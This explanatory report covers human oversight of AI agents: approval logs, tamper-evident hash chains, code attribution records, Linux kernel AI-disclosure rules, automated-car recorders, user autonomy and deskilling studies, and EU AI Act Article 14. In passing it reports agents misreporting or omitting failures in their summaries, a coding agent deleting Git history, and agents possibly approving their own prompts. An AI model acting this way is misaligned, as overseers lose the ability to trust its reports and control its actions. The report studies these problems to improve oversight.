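It is safer for the harness to write the entry in stages under one shared number, recording the proposal first, then the decision and the result as they happen. If it waited until the end, a crash between the approval and the deletion would leave no record of either. With staged writing, she would see an approval with no result and know to check the mailbox.

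The decision field needs four values: accepted, edited, rejected and unanswered. The log should separate unanswered prompts from rejections, even though neither leads to a deletion, because 40 rejections suggest that the assistant makes poor proposals, while 40 unanswered prompts suggest that the owner is asleep or has stopped reading them. For an unanswered prompt, the log should also show how long the harness waited and what it did next.

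### What "approved" can mean

The word "approved" in a log can cover at least four situations:

| What let the action through | What else the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| A person's answer about this action | The prompt and the answer |
| A standing permission | The rule as it read at the time, who created it and when |
| A classifier | Its version, the material it received, its verdict and its reason |
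| No review, because the action was within preset limits | The setting that allowed it |

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 agent actions, the sandbox or the automatic reviewer allowed 9,993. A log that marked all 9,993 as "approved" might reassure an auditor, even though no person had approved any of them individually.

A user can also make two decisions with one click, as with Claude Code's "Yes, and switch to auto mode". The log should record the approved command and the change of mode separately, and each of the classifier's later approvals should refer back to the click that turned on auto mode.

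A log entry with the owner's name on it shows only that an answer came from her account. In the tests of YoloFS, a script answered every prompt with "allow". An agent that controls the screen could in principle press the approval button itself, so it helps to log how each answer was entered. For serious actions, the harness could require a fingerprint or a password that the agent can't supply.

Other companies' logs have the same problem. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. A shop that receives an order from one of these agents may record it as the customer's own click. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature that websites can check against a published key to its web requests. The signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not whether the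 customer approved the purchase.

### How hashes reveal changes to a log

A company that has lost a client's data may be tempted to change "classifier" to "customer" in its log. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that have the same code. The harness calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

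*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), *e*(*n*))

where *e*(*n*) is the *n*th entry, *h*(*n*) is its hash and *H* is the hash function.

A toy version shows what happens when someone alters an entry. Let each entry be a number, and start with a hash of 0. To get the next hash, multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry and keep the last two digits. In the altered log below, someone has changed the second entry from 45 to 46:

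| Entry | Original | Hash | Altered | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 39 | 8 | 88 |

Every hash from the second entry onwards is different. Someone could easily cheat the toy version by adjusting a later entry until the hashes matched again. Real functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes, make that infeasible.

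But someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it, which produces a new chain with no visible errors. To catch this, the owner needs a copy of a recent hash stored where that person can't change it. The harness could email her the latest hash every evening. If someone later rewrites an entry from June, the recalculated hash for that evening won't match the one in her email. They could still rewrite or remove entries added since the last email without being detected.

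The log also needs protection from the agent. An agent with full access to the owner's computer could erase a log stored there, as the coding agent mentioned earlier deleted a project's Git history. The harness can instead send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones.

The hashes show whether someone has changed the entries since the outside copy was made, but not whether the entries were true. If a faulty harness records a classifier's approval as the owner's, the chain will preserve the mistake. The chain also can't reveal an action that never reached the log, such as a script deleting mail without going through the harness. The owner might discover this by comparing the assistant's log with the mail server's independent record. If the server shows 230 deletions and the assistant's log shows 211, something else deleted 19 messages.

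### Tracing a line of code to its origin

Git links its commits with hashes in a similar way. Its "blame" command shows which commit last changed a line of code and who made that commit. But Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that the command doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification that the maker of the Cursor code editor published in January, is a common format for recording this. A record lists the files that changed, the conversations with an AI that contributed to each file, and the range of lines that came from each conversation. It can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation. Each range can have one of four labels:

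- **Human:** a developer wrote the code directly.
- **AI:** a model generated it.
- **Mixed:** a person edited the AI's code, or an AI edited a person's code.
- **Unknown:** the tool can't determine the origin.

Suppose a developer finds a bug in line 58 of a file. To trace it, she would take three steps:

1. She uses blame to find the commit that last changed the line. It was line 50 at the time, because someone has since added eight lines above it.
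2. She looks up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. She finds the range that contains line 50. In the specification's sample record, lines 42 to 67 came from Claude Opus 4.5.

If the record links to the conversation, a reviewer can open it and see whether the model made a mistake or correctly followed a mistaken instruction.

When someone moves those 26 lines to another file, blame may lead only to the commit that moved them. A record can therefore also include a content hash, calculated from the text of the range, so that a tool can find the passage in its new place. If anyone edits even one character, the hash no longer matches. The sample record uses MurmurHash3, a fast function that doesn't resist deliberate forgery, so its content hashes can help find moved code but can't show that nobody tampered with the record.

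Agent Trace records who wrote the code, but it has no field for who accepted it, what they saw or which suggestions they turned down. A passage gets the same "AI" label whether an engineer spent an hour checking it or nobody opened it. "Mixed" covers both a person who renamed one variable in the AI's code and a person who rewrote nearly all of it. Each record refers to lines in the new version, so it can't point to code that the agent deleted. Vendors can add their own fields, including one for approval, but another company's tools might not be able to interpret them.

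The specification leaves open where to store the records, which could be in local files, a database or notes attached to the Git history, and what to do when programmers rewrite that history. They often do this with a rebase, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project and gives them new hashes. The old trace records may then refer to commits that are no longer part of the project. Jujutsu, another version-control system, avoids some of this problem by giving each change an identifier that stays the same after a rebase.

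The format is still rough. The reference to a commit is optional, but the second step of the lookup is impossible without it. The specification's example of a minimal record leaves it out. The sample records also give the version as "0.1.0", although the formal rules allow only two numbers. In April, Thoughtworks reported early support from the coding tools Cline and OpenCode, and suggested that teams assess the format.

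### Commit labels and the Linux kernel

A simpler method is to label a whole commit with a line at the end of its description. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, end their commits with a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies their right to submit the code. In early 2026, the project also began to require an "Assisted-by" line for work done with AI.

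The new label at first named the tool and the model version. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated another developer's change that shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), on the grounds that product names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The change also removed detail that would help someone find all the code from a faulty model. One developer who replied had taught an agent to add what the model helped with, such as design or tests, which may be more useful to a reviewer than the product name.

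Few people used the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports a count in which 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, had the label. One maintainer guessed that around 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes.

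With so many labels missing, a reviewer can learn little from the lack of one. If half of the 18,533 changes involved AI (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 7,380 of the 16,649 unlabelled changes would be AI-assisted. The lack of a label would therefore lower the chance of AI involvement only from 50% to 44%.

The project couldn't easily make people comply. In a kernel mailing list discussion, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), one developer pointed out that contributors can deny using AI and that there is no definite proof. In another thread, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, senior maintainer Kroah-Hartman (2026) argued that the label was already useful for many changes in his areas. But by October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

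At a summit in Prague on 8 October, about 30 leading developers agreed to drop the label. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that contributors must understand their code whatever tools they use. He also worried that a compulsory label might discourage people from using AI tools.

The Linux kernel's current policy, in *AI Coding Assistants*, no longer mentions the label. It forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally make that certification. The person who submits AI-generated code must review it, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug may prepare a fix and a report, but a person must review and send them.

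The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to explain which tools they used, which parts of the contribution those tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts. They can put this information in the description of a change or in the cover letter, an email that introduces a set of changes. A reviewer can learn more from this explanation than from the tag "Assisted-by: LLM", but free text is harder for software to count, and a cover letter doesn't usually become part of the commit history.

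The kernel's sign-off and Agent Trace therefore record almost opposite things:

| Record | Information about the AI | Information about people |
|---|---|---|
| "Assisted-by" label | The contributor reported using AI | None |
| "Signed-off-by" line | None | A named person took responsibility for the change |
| Agent Trace | Which lines a model wrote, and often which model | Which lines a person wrote |
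| Full decision log | What it proposed and which version proposed it | What the person saw, decided and later reversed |

The sign-off is enough for a project that mainly wants someone to answer for each change, but a company that wants to know how often its staff catch the AI's mistakes would need more, because the signed-off version no longer contains the mistakes they fixed.

AI now also reviews changes to the Linux kernel. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes an automated reviewer called Sashiko and a separate effort that runs several leading models on each proposed change. A log that shows only "reviewed" would therefore have the same fault as one that shows only "approved", because it wouldn't show whether a person or an AI did the review.

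### The recorder in an automated car

Carmakers have to separate a person's decisions from a machine's because, after a crash, investigators need to know whether the driver or the software was in control. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver.

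The recorder has a fixed list of events, most of which have a counterpart in the inbox:

| In the car | In the inbox |
|---|---|
| The driver activates the system | The owner starts a run |
| The system asks the driver to take over, and the recorder notes why | The assistant asks the owner for a decision |
| The driver switches the system off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating | The owner stops the run or takes over |
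| The driver doesn't respond, and the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping in its lane | The owner doesn't answer, and the assistant leaves the messages alone |

The log records each event's date, its time to the nearest second and, where relevant, the reason for it. Reasons for a takeover request include a planned event (such as a motorway exit), an unplanned event (such as roadworks) and a system failure. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

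Suppose a car asks its driver to take over at 8:14:10 and crashes at 8:14:21. If the recorder shows a steering override at 8:14:17, the driver had taken control four seconds before the crash. If it shows no override, and an emergency stop starting at 8:14:20, the car was still driving itself. An investigator couldn't tell these cases apart from a log that recorded only "system off" after the crash.

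The regulation also distinguishes deliberate from accidental input. Moving the wheel counts as an override only if the driver uses enough force for long enough, a requirement meant to rule out accidental nudges. An Allow button normally has no such threshold, so an accidental tap on a phone produces the same log entry as a considered decision.

This design needs very little data, and the required fields don't include the car's location or a picture of the driver. An email assistant's log needs more, because an entry makes little sense without the assistant's proposal, and proposals vary far more than a car's requests to take over. A fixed list of events and reasons would still make the assistant's logs easier to search and compare. The car's recorder can show that the driver steered, but not whether he understood the situation in the seven seconds before he did.

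### Draft standards and current products

Two logging standards for AI systems in general were in preparation in 2026. The European one, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (draft prEN 18229-1), is meant to support the logging duty in the EU's AI Act. CEN, a European standards organisation, submitted it to its members for comment in May and plans to publish it in May 2027. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970), sets out common logging capabilities and a way to organise the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the international text a 2026 number but still lists the European version as a final draft.

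The European draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For the AI Act, the term also means, more specifically, that the system's automatic logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

That definition is about the software's behaviour, so a log could meet it without showing whether a person had thought about anything. If the inbox assistant is supposed to delete promotions and does so, the log would show that it stayed within its purpose, regardless of who approved the deletions. The draft does cover people elsewhere, by including events that help the organisation using a system to monitor it. It also has a separate section on the people involved in reviewing remote biometric identification, such as finding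 a face in a crowd.

The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which fits an unanswered approval prompt well. The draft also ties storage times to the kind of harm. If a possible harm is irreversible, the organisation has to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. For the inbox, this would mean keeping the record of a permanent deletion longer than the record of an archived newsletter.

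Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in their index gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without details of the tools used. Twelve had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many business products, public documents didn't make clear whether customers could inspect individual runs. Vendors may keep fuller logs internally, but customers can't use those to check the work themselves.

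### Clicks and summaries as evidence

Even the ten detailed traces may not record human judgement. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the command. A perfect log would have recorded all 910 approvals accurately without showing whether the testers had read what they approved.

The time between the prompt and the answer hints at whether the owner reviewed the proposal. If she had approved the deletion of 212 messages in under a second, she couldn't have read the list. But the 47 seconds in the example don't prove that she did, because she might have been doing something else. Opening the list is better evidence, and removing the landlord's message from it is better still, since she could hardly have done that without looking. Edits and well-chosen refusals therefore reveal more about a reviewer's attention than approvals do, although a reviewer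 who rightly approves a run of good proposals will leave neither in the log.

The assistant's own summary is weaker evidence than a click because it can be false, like the accounts some agents gave of their work in the previous sections. It can also mislead by leaving something out, such as a missing file that kept the agent from finishing.

The Linux kernel's policy is meant to prevent such omissions. It requires an AI assistant that can't build or test its fix to say so, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. Such instructions are useful, but a model may not follow them. If the harness logs the result of every tool call, the error message about the missing file will be in the log even if the model doesn't mention it. For the inbox, the number of deleted messages should come from the mail server, and a product that displays the assistant's summary should show that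 number next to it.

The visible reasoning in an action trace is text that the model produced. It may help explain a strange choice, but the harness cannot independently confirm that it describes what led to the action. A log can keep this reasoning in a separate field, labeled as the model's account.

### Who else can read the log?

The fields that make a log informative also make it intrusive. The example entry shows when the owner was working, which device she used, whom she corresponds with and how long she hesitated. If she is an employee, her manager could use the same entries to rank staff by how quickly they approve requests. Staff who know this may answer faster, or open every list without reading it, which would make the log a less reliable measure of their attention.

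People also seem to withhold information when a record could be used against them. Some Linux kernel contributors left out a one-line label because they feared criticism for using AI. Agent Trace's conversation links could reveal far more, including a developer's half-formed questions and any confidential material she pasted into the chat. A company that wants developers to keep honest records could let reviewers see where the code came from but require a specific reason, such as an investigation, before anyone opens the conversation.

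Logs can also undermine deletion. If the owner permanently deletes a message but the log contains its text, the message still exists, including anything the sender wrote about other people. Logging only the mail server's number for each message avoids most of this problem, but once the message is gone, she can't use the number to find out what she lost. A compromise is to keep the sender and subject for as long as she might want to reverse or dispute the deletion, then erase them.

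Erasing details from a hash chain would normally break it, so the harness can store them separately and put only their hash in the chain. Short details such as an email address are still easy to guess from their hash, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one until they find a match. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and erase the number when it erases the details.

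Some people who use the log need only part of it. The owner may want to see every sender, but the vendor's engineers could use just the decision fields, without names or subject lines, to study how often people edit the assistant's proposals. The system can also log who opens the full entries, so the owner can find out who has been reading about her mail.

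## How does oversight change as users gain experience and agents work longer?

In her first week, the owner of the inbox may approve each deletion. Six months later, she may let the assistant work through Friday morning by itself and interrupt it only when something looks odd. Her log would then contain fewer approvals and perhaps more interruptions, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether she had become a better supervisor or had stopped paying attention.

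### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which estimated how many agent actions were irreversible, also measured how much independence people give its agents. It used two sources. Claude Code provided whole sessions, so the researchers could follow work from start to finish, but nearly all of it was programming. The company's public interface, which other businesses use to build their own agents, covered thousands of customers but showed only single tool calls. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the material, so Claude classified it.

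Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who checks each action before it runs can correct the agent at the approval prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt it. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

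Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have approved actions manually only because they hadn't changed the setting. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

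The time between interruptions also depends on how long turns last. If new users' turns lasted one minute and experienced users' turns lasted two, then over 100 turns new users would interrupt five times in 100 minutes, or once every 20 minutes. Experienced users would interrupt nine times in 200 minutes, or about once every 22 minutes. They would interrupt nearly twice as often per turn, but the agent would run slightly longer between interruptions.

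These lengths are invented. Real turns were mostly short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew quickly. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January.

On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were therefore less involved in the complex work, which is probably harder to check. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

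### When the agent stops itself

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their causes. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
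| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

The two main reasons for interrupting require different amounts of attention. A user must follow the work closely to spot a technical mistake, but may need only a glance at the screen to see that the agent is stuck. The table has no separate category for preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The five reasons listed account for only 68% of interruptions.

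On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model can recognise some of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Features such as plan mode could also affect how often it asks.

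To judge the timing of an agent's questions, researchers would need to know when a question was necessary, which a count of questions doesn't show. Suppose that 20 of 100 complex tasks contain an ambiguity that only the user can settle. One agent asks about 18 of those and 6 of the other 80. Another asks about 4 of the 20 and 20 of the other 80. Both ask 24 questions, but the first guesses in 2 of the ambiguous tasks and the second guesses in 16.

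The inbox assistant could fail in the same way. If the model takes "old mail" to mean everything from before this year, it may have no reason to ask before it starts deleting. The February figures may also be out of date, because they predate auto mode, which discourages such questions.

### What a 27-hour task measures

Agents can now attempt much longer jobs than most people gave them in February. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that agents can complete with a given chance of success, known as their "time horizon". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time.

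The 27 hours is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent five times faster would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours. The people METR times are professionals with little or no background in the project, so someone who already knows the project might need less time.

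In February, Anthropic similarly compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. It warned that the two figures weren't directly comparable, but concluded that people give models less independence than the models can handle.

That may be true of many short tasks, but a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent alone. Someone who hands an agent ten tasks at the limit of its ability should expect about five failures and has to find them. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work.

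Experience could help users oversee agents, because failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A user who learns which kinds of task her agent fails at can watch those and let the agent do the others unwatched. She may have to relearn this when the vendor changes the model.

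Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who knew the subject had to catch those failures because no automatic check would have.

### The irony of automation

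In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make people worse at the job it leaves them. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators still have to monitor the automated process and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use and knowledge of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but an operator responding to a sudden fault has no time for that. The operator also needs more skill than usual because the plant is already behaving abnormally.

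Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The computer also works faster than operators do and takes more factors into account, so they can't check every decision as it happens and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

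Few turns in Claude Code were long enough to reach the half-hour limit. Coding agents tend to produce more than people can read, which makes rare mistakes easy to miss. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this pushes people towards shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also argue that as people do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to catch mistakes.

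Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, oversimplified plans, which will then get even less scrutiny. The paper presents this loop as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

Anthropic interprets its data more optimistically. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. The disagreement is over whether a user who can intervene will notice when she should.

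Some evidence supports the pessimistic view. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. But Samir Passi co-wrote both that paper and the one by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, but that was within a session, not over months of use.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so some tasks counted as successes could contain mistakes that neither Claude nor the staff noticed.

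A better test would be to plant the same fault midway through a run for people with 10 sessions and people with 750, then count how many stopped it in time. The interruption rate can't measure this because it leaves out every fault that nobody stopped.

Later users may not be good supervisors, even if February's experienced users were. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Many of Claude Code's early users had presumably learned to program without an agent, and the default settings required them to approve its actions at first. Newcomers on most plans now start in auto mode. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, so there is also more work to review.

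### Does working with AI erode skill?

The most direct evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, sometimes with AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the procedures they did without AI.

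That is a large drop in something that matters to patients. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the kinds of patients or some other trend over those months could explain part of it.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures. They worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more:

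| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but afterwards they performed about as well as they had before.

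The trial doesn't rule out a small loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range. The studies counted different growths, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a loss as large as the Polish one isn't inevitable. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the results for them are less certain.

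Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The finding may reflect effort during the task, but it doesn't measure whether they can catch an error later.

Experiments with learners show more clearly that the way people use AI affects how well they learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

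*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other experiments, whose results are mixed. In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later work without AI, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But in an experiment with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it, mainly among those who had used it to explain concepts. Participants chose how to use the AI in each case, so the people who delegated may already have differed from the others.

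The same problem affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). When they later worked without AI, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

Delegation can also leave people with little memory of their own work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while students without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. Programmers who can't remember their code will find it hard to judge an agent's changes to it.

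These studies measure how well people do a task themselves, which is only part of supervising an agent. The risk is probably greatest for people who never learn the task and those who use agents most. Anthropic found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week using it.

### Which remedies have people tested on agents?

Mitchell and colleagues' paper lists many remedies but contains no experiment of its own. Four of them deal most directly with fading attention and skill:

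| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The owner names the senders she wants to keep before she sees the assistant's list | An experiment with AI-written plans found no reliable benefit |
| Summaries that restore context | After two hours' work, a prompt shows her original request and what the assistant has done since | An experiment with simulated agent requests found a clear benefit from added context |
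| Rotation | In an office, a colleague takes over the reviewing at midday | Mitchell and colleagues cite older research on other kinds of automation |
| Practice without AI | She sorts a day's mail herself once a month | Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial with agents |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking users extra questions and having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested such questions on AI-written plans. Buçinca and colleagues found some benefit from steps like these, but their study was about choosing food, not supervising an agent.

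Restoring context looks more promising, but participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues judged short scenarios rather than returning to a job after several hours. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs.

Rotation gives each reviewer a rest, but the next one starts without understanding the work so far. The operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to gain that understanding. If reviewers changed every hour, they could spend much of their time catching up, so rotation probably works best between separate tasks. Someone who uses an assistant at home usually has nobody to rotate with.

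Bainbridge also recommended practice, either by briefly taking manual control each shift or by using a simulator. The inbox's owner could sort 50 messages by hand and then compare her choices with the assistant's. This would keep her familiar with her mail and might reveal a mistake that no prompt had shown her. Bainbridge warned that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work. A company that cut training because its agent rarely failed would be ignoring this warning.

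Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to test reviewers. Bainbridge would probably have been wary of this, since *Ironies of Automation* warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A company could reduce this distrust by telling reviewers straight after each test that the error was planted.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This makes adaptation harder but not impossible. For example, people could learn which tasks an agent fails at.

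Some safeguards don't depend on the user's attention. Bainbridge argued that an alarm should catch rare events, and that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and loses little. This is usually true of pausing an inbox assistant. The harness could pause the run whenever the assistant tries to delete more than 50 messages in a minute, or any message from someone the owner has written to, and wait for the owner to review it.

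## What does the law require of these controls?

Most of the controls described so far exist because vendors chose to build them. No law requires the vendor of an inbox assistant to pause it after 50 deletions, for example. The EU's AI Act will make some of these controls compulsory, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and not before December 2027.

### Which systems and companies does the Act cover?

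Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's wording after this year's changes. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body must check before sale under EU law, as with some medical devices and lifts. Or it may have one of the specific uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

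A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a hiring tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The owner of the inbox is neither if she uses her assistant only for private mail. If she uses the assistant to run a business, she is a deployer, but tidying an inbox isn't a listed use, so the high-risk duties still wouldn't apply.

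### What Article 14 requires

Suppose the supermarket chain gets 500 applications for jobs as store managers, and the tool gives each a score out of 100. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the tool or specify measures for the chain to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able to do five things:

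| What Article 14 covers | What it could mean for a recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's abilities and limits, and monitoring it for faults | She knows that the tool scores foreign qualifications unreliably, and can see if scores suddenly drop |
| Remaining aware of automation bias | Her training covers the tendency to trust a high score |
| Interpreting the output correctly | She knows whether 70 means a 70% match with the job or a better score than 70% of applicants |
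| Deciding not to use the system, or disregarding, overriding or reversing its output | She can interview someone who scored 35, or restore a rejected application |
| Intervening, or interrupting the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | She can halt a batch of rejection emails and see who has already received one |

These duties cover what the product must allow people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They don't require the recruiter to catch any particular share of the tool's mistakes. The duty on automation bias is especially modest because it is about awareness, and a person can know about the bias and still follow bad advice.

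The Act doesn't define a safe state, but an instant stop that corrupts data, as OpenClaw's old stop command could, probably wouldn't leave the system in one. Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping and no rule for restarting, whereas the factory standard ISO 13850 requires a manual reset. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Two reviewers catch more false matches when they work separately. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm a false match 4% of the time. If one copies the other's answer half the time, the figure rises to 12%.

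EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

### Logs and the people who oversee

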